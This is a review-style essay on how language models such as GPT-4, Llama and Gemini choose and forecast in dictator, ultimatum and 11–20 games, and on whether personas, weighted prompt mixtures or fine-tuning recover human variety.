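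Six of the experiments allowed only two choices, giving nothing or giving everything, and GPT-4's predictions were further off than before. Depending on the verb in the instructions, between 5% and 29.5% of people gave everything, while GPT-4 predicted between 32.5% and 55%. A belief that people divide things equally can't explain these errors, because an equal split wasn't an option.

### Caution or optimism

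Uncertainty could explain some of these errors if it pulled GPT-4's predictions toward a flat distribution, in which each of the eleven steps gets 9.1%. An equal mix of the flat and human distributions would have 21.9% of people giving nothing, 17.5% giving half and 8.8% giving everything. The first two figures are close to GPT-4's actual predictions, so uncertainty alone could explain why it predicted too few selfish people and too few equal splits, but not why it predicted that 21.6% would give everything.

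Predictions for games that allow taking are even harder to explain as hedging. In one of John List's versions, the dictator could give up to $5 or take up to $5, so a forecaster who knew nothing about people's behavior would guess an average of zero. People took a great deal, averaging −0.496 on a scale where gifts are positive, but GPT-4 predicted a gift of 0.32. It did get the direction of one effect right, since it expected fewer people to give, and far fewer to give half, once taking was possible.

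GPT-4 was also poor at predicting which experiments would produce larger gifts. Across the paper's list of standard games, the correlation between predicted and actual average gifts is about zero. GPT-4's predictions miss by about 15 percentage points on average, while predicting 28% every time, the average in Engel's meta-analysis, would miss by about 7. GPT-4 seems to have answered each of these prompts only once, so random variation in its answers may hide some skill. Its training data probably included some of the results, but its predictions were no better for experiments that were online before 2021, within the period the data covered.

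Seven entries in the list come closest to showing GPT-4 mistaking a norm for what people do. All are from one study, and their labels combine "social norm" with words such as "should" or "approved". GPT-4 predicted average gifts of 56 to 80% in these conditions, while people gave 23 to 31%. In the study's control condition, it predicted 41% and people gave 29%. If the labels reflect the instructions, mentioning a norm greatly raised GPT-4's predictions but had little effect on what people gave. However, the predictions exceed an equal split, so GPT-4 would have had to misjudge the norm itself as well as how closely people follow it. Excluding these seven entries reduces its average overestimate from about 12 points to about 10.

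Capraro and colleagues also tried Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, which did much worse. Bard confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game and gave estimates that didn't add up to 1,000 people, even after several corrections. At one point it wrote that most people would offer about half, "as this is seen as a fair offer". This is exactly the inference the stereotype explanation describes, from the norm to what people do. But Bard wrote it only after the researchers had objected to its previous answer, and its other answers were so confused that this one sentence is weak evidence.

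It is unclear why GPT-4's forecasts were too optimistic. Capraro and colleagues mention two possible causes, its training data and the later training on human feedback, which might have led it to portray people too favourably. Shapira and colleagues' results give little support to the second explanation, since their chat models usually predicted one-shot play better than base models did. However, the correlations they used might not reveal forecasts that are consistently too optimistic.

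### People overestimate generosity too

If people also overestimate how much others give, a model's overestimate would be weaker evidence that it mistakes the fairness norm for what people do. Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez (2017), in *Humans expect generosity*, asked 205 people in Spain and Mexico to guess how many of ten units a dictator had given, and paid them for accuracy. The most common guess was an equal split, and 60% of the guesses were 4 or more. In most versions of the experiment, only about 10 to 15% of people guessed that the dictator had given nothing.

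These guesses were fairly accurate in four of the six versions. They were too high in the other two, because the dictators gave less but the guesses stayed about the same. One of these versions had large stakes, and the other used dictators who had taken part in an earlier experiment and were no longer there. So people, like GPT-4, may expect much the same generosity even when circumstances make others less generous.

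However, people and GPT-4 made different errors. People seldom expected a gift above half, while GPT-4 predicted that a fifth of dictators would give everything. If GPT-4 had learned only people's expectations of each other, it should have predicted many gifts of exactly half and hardly any full gifts. The comparison is rough because each person guessed one gift, while GPT-4 described a whole population. People were also paid far more for an exact guess than for a near miss, which encouraged them to name the most likely amount.

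Brañas-Garza and colleagues also had 50 dictators guess what another dictator had given. Half guessed exactly the amount they had given. Their own choice may have shaped their view of others, or they may have given what they thought was usual. If a model gave half and predicted that others would give half, we couldn't tell which of these explanations applied either.

### GPT-4 did not think everyone was fair

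GPT-4's own choices differed from its predictions of what people would do. In Mei and colleagues' sessions, it gave exactly $50 every time. In the sample forecast that Capraro and colleagues print in full, it expected 200 of 1,000 people to keep everything, 350 to split equally, 50 to give everything away and the rest to choose something in between. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 28 points.

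The model's forecast of what people give can't explain its own choices in any simple way. If it had given the average amount it expected from others, it would have given about $42. The forecast had no clear most common gift to copy, because the model predicted similar shares of people giving nothing and giving half (and, in the 41 games with full distributions, giving everything). If it had imitated a randomly chosen person from the forecast, its gifts would have varied widely. It gave half, the amount people rate most appropriate.

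The evidence favors the view that GPT-4 followed a norm about how one should choose. It overestimated how generous people are, not how equally they divide, and the error was much too small to explain why it gave half in every session. A real weakness of this evidence is that the two findings come from different studies, with different instructions and perhaps different versions of GPT-4.

The forecasts also support the idea that models know people vary but don't show that variety in their own answers. GPT-4 forecast a distribution of human choices with three peaks, though it got their heights wrong, while its own choices as a dictator had only one peak.

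### Why knowing the norm leads people and models to different gifts

People know the norm too, and many of them keep the money anyway. Niszczota and Antoniou discuss a simple formula from Fehr and Schurtenberger that explains how. A player values money but pays a psychological cost for falling short of the norm, and the cost grows with the square of the shortfall. Adapted to the dictator game, with s for the share given and a norm of half, it reads

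$$U = \begin{cases} w(1-s) - \gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-s\right)^2 & \text{if } s < \tfrac{1}{2} \\ w(1-s) & \text{if } s \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

Here γ measures how much the player cares about the norm. The weight w on the player's own money is an addition, and the original formula has w = 1. As long as w is above zero, the best gift is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} - \frac{w}{2\gamma}$$

or nothing, if that number is negative. With w = 1, a player whose γ is 1 or less keeps everything, one with a γ of 2 gives 25%, and one with a γ of 5 gives 40%. They all agree about what is right. They give different amounts because they care about it to different degrees.

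If w is zero, the player has no use for the money, and giving less than half only makes the player worse off, however small γ is. Players who cared about the norm to very different degrees would therefore all give at least half. The idea that models are generous because they have nothing to lose couldn't explain on its own why they choose half over any other amount. A norm of giving half explains that choice, because a player with no stake in the money has no reason to give less than the norm.

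The formula allows gifts of more than half, because when w is zero every gift from half upwards is equally good. Higher approval for the equal split would explain why a model chooses exactly half, and a model without that preference might give $70 or $90. The formula also fits reasoning models if working through the payoffs leads them to treat points as a goal, which would raise w. This doesn't show that models compute anything like the formula, only that a learned norm and indifference to money can work together.

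### Putting all three questions to one model

A direct test would ask the same version of a model to choose, to predict and to judge, with the same description of the game and the same sampling settings. Some of the possible results would be much more informative than others:

| Gives | Predicts that people give | Judges best | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Often nothing, often half | Half | Follows a norm it knows others break |
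| Half | Nearly always half | Half | Has an idealized picture, which may or may not drive its choice |
| Half | Often nothing, often half | No gift in particular | Has a habit of answering "half" |
| Little | Often nothing, often half | Half | Knows the norm but puts its payoff first |

Each question needs a fresh context, because an earlier answer that the equal split is right might bias the model towards a matching gift of half. We also need to repeat each question many times to tell whether a model's judgements and forecasts vary as little as its gifts.

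In the standard game, a model could answer half whether asked what it would give, what is right to give or what people would give, so the game can't show whether its choice follows its judgement or its forecast. The multiplier that Dodivers and Rafai used would help to separate the answers. When each gift triples, giving $25 out of $100 equalizes payoffs. If a model judged that gift to be right and gave it, while predicting that people would give a different amount, its choice would be following its judgement. If it gave $50 after judging $25 to be right and predicting some other amount, its choice would be following neither. Games with earned money or an option to take would separate the three answers in other ways.

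In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 models judge more than 40,000 made-up decisions in social dilemmas, and the same approach would work for gifts in the dictator game. For forecasts, Hu, Baumann and colleagues, in *SimBench*, combine 20 datasets into one standard benchmark because they consider the existing tests a patchwork whose results can't be compared, a criticism that also applies to GPT-4's record here.

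Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, found that GPT-3.5 gave altruistic suggestions that did not account for the strategic risk in the ultimatum game. But asking for advice can't replace asking for a judgement, because advice depends on what the adviser thinks the person wants. The models in Cook and colleagues' study that shared equally as players but not as advisers may have judged an equal split to be right in both roles.

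The three questions would be most informative if researchers also asked them at OLMo 2's training checkpoints. If chat training increased how much the model gives but left its predictions of what people give unchanged, it would have changed the model's behavior without changing its beliefs about people.

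## Whether personas, examples or fine-tuning bring back human variety

GPT-4 always gave half as a dictator, but it predicted that people's gifts would vary widely. If the flattening explanation is right, a suitable prompt or some further training should bring out the other kinds of player. Researchers have tried to recover this variety by assigning personas, showing models examples of human answers, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized set of data.

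### Who supplies the variety

A researcher can easily fake a human-looking spread of answers by writing it into the prompts. If half the copies of a model are told to give nothing and the other half to give $50, the answers will have both human peaks. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, showed the danger of this using a different game. They prompted each agent to pick one particular number every time. Mixed in the right proportions, the agents matched the human answers perfectly, but they kept picking the same numbers after the rules changed and people changed their choices.

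If a researcher uses persona c with frequency q(c), the distribution of gifts g is

$$p(g) = \sum_c q(c)\,p(g \mid c)$$

The researcher controls q(c), and the model supplies p(g | c), the probability of each gift under a given persona. How much the model contributes depends on the persona. "You always give nothing" already specifies the gift. "You are selfish" gives only a motive, so the model must infer how much a selfish dictator would give. "You are a married 45-year-old teacher" doesn't mention generosity, so any effect on giving must come from what the model has learned about such people.

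Telling a model what motive to have does change its behavior. Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be selfish or altruistic. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) cites this work as evidence that personas can influence a model's output. Llama 3.1 8B likewise gave much less when told it was selfish than when told it was generous. So these models can play more than one kind of player, as the flattening explanation requires, but the researcher still decided which kinds to include and how many of each.

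Varied personas don't guarantee varied answers. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that a model tends to act as an "average persona", giving the answers typical of a population and leaving out much of the variation around them. In a number-guessing game they discuss, GPT-4's answers peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers between those peaks much less often than people did. Most of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed compared their results with some human benchmark, but fewer than half explicitly checked the variance. Most of those that did found less variance than among people.

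Whether a lack of variety matters depends on what the simulation is for. If every simulated proposer offered the human average of about 40% and every responder accepted anything above 30%, no offer would be rejected, whereas people reject about one in six. Other simulations need less variety. Wu and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which separate neighborhoods emerge even though all the agents have the same preferences. When a simulation has too little variance, they recommend limiting claims to broad group-level patterns.

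### Random personas in the dictator game

The personas in Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (2026; preprint 2024) mostly don't specify how a person's traits affect giving, and leave that to the model. Each trial described a randomly generated American, with an age from 20 to 60, a gender, an education, an income, an occupation and several other details, plus one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The dictator game also varied at random. The recipient was a friend, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a stranger they would never meet. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator alone received an extra $10 to $100, so giving away half of the extra money made them equal. In some trials the dictator could also take money from the recipient.

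The main comparison covers ten models: GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3. Developers have since replaced all of them with newer versions. Most of the models usually gave either nothing or half. Ma's human benchmark is Engel's meta-analysis, in which about 42% of people gave something other than nothing, half or everything. Such gifts are mostly missing from the models' answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama came closest to a continuous distribution.

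Ma counts the two clusters as a failure to reproduce human variety, but they are closer to what people do than the half that many models always give without a persona. We can't attribute the second peak to the personas, though, because the distribution pools different recipients, sums and rules as well as different personas. A model that always gave friends half and strangers nothing would produce the same two peaks even if it ignored the persona. Every trial had a persona, so we can't compare the results with the same games played without one.

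Ma's screening of the answers could also have affected the peaks. Models had to calculate both players' final amounts, and Ma kept only trials with correct arithmetic. The 70-billion-parameter Llama passed in 96% of trials, but the smallest Qwen in only 5%. A gift of zero leaves both amounts unchanged and is the easiest to calculate, so the screening may have kept too many selfish answers from the weaker models.

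### Whether traits moved giving as they do in people

Ma's regressions test the personas better than the overall distribution does, since they estimate the effect of each trait separately. Ma compared the direction of each effect with the direction found in human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched on 10 of 14 factors, the most of any model, and GPT-4o matched on 2. But a model would match on about seven by chance if every factor had a clear effect in a random direction.

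The factors also include features of the game, which had much more consistent effects across models than personal traits did. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards than to one they would never meet, and most gave less when they could take as well as give. Among the personal traits, a higher household income increased giving in the Gemma and Llama models but reduced it in the Phi and Qwen models. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 405B made extraverts more generous, as human studies suggest, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama made introverts more generous. None of the personality dimensions had a significant effect on GPT-4o.

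Ma thinks training against stereotypes may explain why GPT-4o matched so few human patterns. If developers train a model not to treat people differently by gender or income, it may also stop using those details to predict how generous someone is. This side effect is plausible, but it differs from flattening, in which the model still has the links between traits and choices but needs the right prompt to show them. Training against stereotypes might remove those links or stop the model from using them under any ordinary prompt.

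A second version of the experiment helps tell these possibilities apart. Ma asked the models to predict what a person with the given traits would do, instead of playing that person. If the models had accurate information about how traits affect giving but didn't use it when they played, their predictions should have matched the human patterns much better than their choices did. GPT-4o's score rose only from 2 to 4, and the best score stayed at 10. So the models may have had little accurate information of this kind, although a model could also avoid stereotypes when it predicts.

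A model can match the direction of an effect without matching its size. In the Perm group's study of gender, the size was also close, with a gap between women and men of 61 cents out of $10 for the models and 78 cents for people, but the models' average gifts were far higher than people's.

### Traits measured in real people

Kitadai and colleagues gave their models more informative personas. They took the traits of 1,000 Americans from a survey with real monetary incentives and gave each of 1,000 agents one person's profile. A full profile contained 21 measures of economic behavior, including altruism, trust, patience, attitudes to risk and dislike of having more or less than others, along with age, gender, country and a score on a reasoning test. A shorter version used six of the 21 measures.

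The agents played the ultimatum game with 100 coins worth 10 cents each, under the instructions from an earlier human experiment. As responders, they judged 1,000 offers sampled from that experiment. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so nearly all the variety in the agents' offers had to come from the differences between profiles. They report a Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's, in hundredths, with lower numbers meaning a closer match:

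| Model | Offers: no persona | Offers: 6 traits | Offers: 21 traits | Responses: no persona | Responses: 6 traits | Responses: 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With the better of the two profiles, the distance fell by 14% to 33% for offers and by 58% to 69% for responses. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that responding is easier to steer because a responder only has to judge a fixed offer, and traits such as inequality aversion directly affect that judgment. A proposer also has to anticipate how the responder will react.

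The distances for offers seem too small, though, which makes them hard to interpret. Without a persona, Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time, so its Wasserstein distance from people should be roughly the average gap between a human offer and 40. The distance in the table is about 1.5 coins. But Kitadai and colleagues say that people tend to offer close to 50, and if only a quarter of people offered 50, they alone would add 2.5 coins to the average gap.

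One possible cause is that the calculation compared the heights of the bars in the two charts without regard to the amount each bar stood for. With 101 possible offers, and a most common human offer that a quarter of people make, a model that always repeats one offer would then score

$$\frac{2(1-0.25)}{101} \approx 0.0149$$

which is Gemini's published figure. This is a guess from the size of the numbers. If it is right, a model that always offered 90 would score the same as one that always offered 40, and the improvement in the table shows that offers became less concentrated but not that they moved closer to human amounts.

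The published charts show more than these scores. Without personas, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, while with personas their acceptance rates rose gradually with the offer, as people's do. Personas also spread out Claude's offers below 50. But GPT-4o's most common offer moved from 40 to 50, and Gemini's offers went from nearly always 40 to a sharp peak at 50, far less variety than a thousand people would show, even though Gemini was given a thousand different profiles.

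### The right distribution from the wrong people

Even a perfect match with the human distribution wouldn't show that the personas worked properly. Suppose a population consists of equal numbers of altruistic people, who give $50, and selfish people, who give nothing. A model that got the link backwards would still reproduce the distribution:

| | Altruistic persona | Selfish persona | Average if half are altruistic | Average if 80% are altruistic |
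|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $50 | $0 | $25 | $40 |
| Model | $0 | $50 | $25 | $10 |

In the original population, the model matches people's average gift and standard deviation, and the Wasserstein distance is zero. The error appears only when someone uses the personas for their intended purpose, such as predicting how a different group would behave. When 80% of the population are altruists, people's average gift rises by $15, but the model's falls by $15.

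Models can probably tell "altruistic" from "selfish", but how giving relates to patience or household income is much less obvious, and Ma's models often disagreed about such links. Kitadai and colleagues couldn't check their models person by person because the traits came from one group of people and the human game results from another. They acknowledge this limitation and say that ideally both would be collected from the same participants.

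With such data, a researcher could give a model each participant's profile and compare its answer with what that participant did. As a check, the researcher could also shuffle the profiles, so that each participant's choice is compared with the answer for somebody else's traits. Shuffling leaves the overall distribution of the model's answers unchanged, so any measure that compares only distributions would give the same score. If the errors for individual participants didn't grow after shuffling, the profiles would have added variety without helping to predict what each participant gives.

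### Fitting agents to human choices

Manning and Horton used human data to choose their agents. In one application, they started from simple dictator games by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which the dictator chooses between two fixed divisions. For example, "Left" might give the recipient 400 and the dictator 600, while "Right" gives the recipient 700 and the dictator 300.

GPT-4o played six of these games 1,000 times each, with no persona and at a temperature of 1. It strongly favored "Right" in nearly all of them. People divided fairly evenly between the options in every game but one, where they all chose "Right". On average, GPT-4o's share of "Left" choices differed from the human share by 42 percentage points. Because each game had only two options, a failure to think of unusual amounts can't explain the narrow answers. A habit of picking the second option could have contributed,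 however, and swapping the labels would test for that.

Charness and Rabin explained people's choices by a mix of self-interest, concern for the combined payoff and dislike of inequality. Manning and Horton turned these motives into a prompt with three settings, each from 1 to 10, and built a population of three agents with different settings. A search procedure tried 20 such populations and kept the one whose choices were closest to people's across the six games. They then tested the chosen agents on games that had played no part in the fitting. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

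| Games | GPT-4o without a persona | Fitted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for fitting | 42 | 20 |
| 20 two-stage games, first player | 52 | 17 |
| 20 two-stage games, second player | 29 | 15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 26 | 21 |

In the two-stage games, the first player either picks a division or lets the second player choose between two others. For the three-player games, Manning and Horton recruited 494 new participants and registered their predictions in advance. The last row is therefore the strictest test, and it also shows the smallest gain.

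Part of the improvement probably comes from making GPT-4o less one-sided. Judging by the published human results, predicting an even split in every two-stage game would give an error of roughly 20 points for the first player and 26 for the second. The fitted agents did only slightly better than that for the first player, with an error of 17 points, but much better for the second, with an error of 15. So they captured something about people's motives, at least in the second role. People also split fairly evenly in most of the three-player games, so an even-split forecast would be a useful comparison there too.

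We can learn little about real people from the settings. One of the three agents has the maximum score for both self-interest and dislike of inequality, which is an odd combination of motives. The search tried 20 of about 167 million possible three-agent populations, so quite different settings might have fitted equally well.

However, the personas did have to differ in something that the model associates with the choice. As a control, Manning and Horton repeated the search with agents that differed in their fondness for the television comedy *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. No combination brought the choices closer to people's in the six original games, and in the three-player games these agents did slightly worse than GPT-4o with no persona.

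### A weighted mixture and the 11–20 game

A second method keeps the prompts fixed and fits the number of agents who receive each one. The researcher writes several candidate prompts and records the model's distribution of answers under each. If P is the human distribution and $\hat P_\theta$ the model's distribution under prompt θ, the weights solve

$$\min_w\; d\Big(P,\ \sum_\theta w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big) \quad \text{with } w_\theta \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1$$

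where d measures the distance between two distributions. Suppose that in the dictator game a "selfish" prompt always produces $0 and a "fair" prompt always produces $50. For a population in which half the people give each amount, the best weights are one half and one half. If the fair prompt produced $40 instead, no choice of weights would match the population, because nobody in it gives $40. The method can change how common each kind of player is, but it can't correct how the model plays that kind.

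Manning and Horton applied this method to the 11–20 money request game, a game about strategic reasoning that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. In the original experiment, 32% of 108 students asked for 17 and 30% asked for 18. GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of its answers.

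The ten candidate prompts described different depths of reasoning. The fitted mixture put 47% of the weight on players who vary between one and three steps of reasoning and 34% on players who vary between zero and five. It brought the model's answers much closer to the students' choices, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when one distribution predicts another perfectly, from 2.7 to 0.3. With the same weights, the divergence fell by 84% and 71% in two variants of the game that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. In these same variants, the agents that always pick one number did worse than GPT-4o with no persona.

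Results were similar in new games. In four games with 955 new participants, the mixture's error was 53% to 73% lower than the unprompted model's. Manning and Horton then drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320 and had thousands of people play them. In the average game, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as the unprompted model did. It also did better than standard game theory and an established psychological model of strategic reasoning.

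This is good evidence that GPT-4o can imitate many kinds of player in situations it has probably never seen. It doesn't show that the model can estimate how common each kind is, because the weights came from Arad and Rubinstein's students. Several prompts tell an agent to "vary" between levels, so the researchers asked for some of the variety within agents too. Researchers could test whether the model can estimate the weights by asking for them before giving it any human data. GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game suggest that the model would list roughly the right types but get their proportions wrong.

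The game also has little to do with fairness. It may be easier to get a model to reason one step further than to get it to keep money that its training has taught it to share. The smaller improvement in the three-player allocation games is consistent with this.

### Examples and fine-tuning

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the 11–20 game, shows how much harder it is to recover human variety with general-purpose methods. The researchers ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models between February and April 2024. The models are now several generations old, so the results are historical, but researchers still use the methods.

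None of the eight models matched the human distribution. Most chose 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's answers varied more than people's, but it spread them over amounts that people rarely choose, so adding variety alone would not have fixed the problem. Telling the models to reason step by step, to play as a human or to play rationally didn't help, although some of these instructions changed the answers considerably. Translating the game into Chinese, Spanish or German also changed the answers considerably.

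Gao and colleagues next gave the models three sample answers with reasons. The models largely copied them, so their answers clustered around high or low numbers depending on the samples. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper, which contains the human results, brought their answers closer to people's, but the difference remained statistically significant.

The researchers succeeded only when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original participants' choices and reasons. Afterwards, a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from the human ones, but it could still distinguish those of GPT-3.5, which had the same fine-tuning.

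It is not surprising that fine-tuning can restore variety, because ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for assigning the right probabilities. Suppose half the training answers in a dictator game are $0 and half are $50. The average loss that training tries to reduce is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p(0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p(50)$$

which is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of one half. A model that always said $50 would have an infinite loss, since it would treat half of the data as impossible. Preference training can push a model towards the single answer that raters like best, while this kind of training penalizes it for leaving out any answer that people give.

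For the same reason, the success is weak support for the flattening explanation. The variety may have come from the fine-tuning data rather than from GPT-4o's earlier training. Gao and colleagues compared the model's answers with the same answers they had trained it on, so it could have matched them by learning how often people chose each number, much as Manning and Horton's fixed-number agents did. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that the model had learned what kind of answer the experimenters wanted, not how to reason like a person.

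In the dictator and ultimatum games, there is also a risk that a model producing a human-looking distribution is recalling published results. Gao and colleagues asked the models to write out the rules of the 11–20 game and of a much better-known guessing game. The models hardly ever got the 11–20 game's rules right, but they got the guessing game's rules right 75% to 100% of the time. The dictator and ultimatum games are at least as famous as the guessing game.

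Later projects trained models on much more human data. Suh and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned models on large-scale survey data to predict the distribution of opinions, and Binz and co-authors (2025) trained a model on people's choices in many psychology experiments. With so many tasks, researchers can hold some back and test whether the model has learned anything beyond the frequencies in its training data.

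A researcher could run a simple version of that test with the dictator game by fine-tuning a model on human gifts from the ordinary game, then having it play a version with tripled gifts, where giving $25 equalizes the payoffs. If the model had learned about kinds of players, its peak at $50 should move to $25 and its peak at zero should stay. If it had only learned how often people give each amount, the peaks would remain at $50 and zero.
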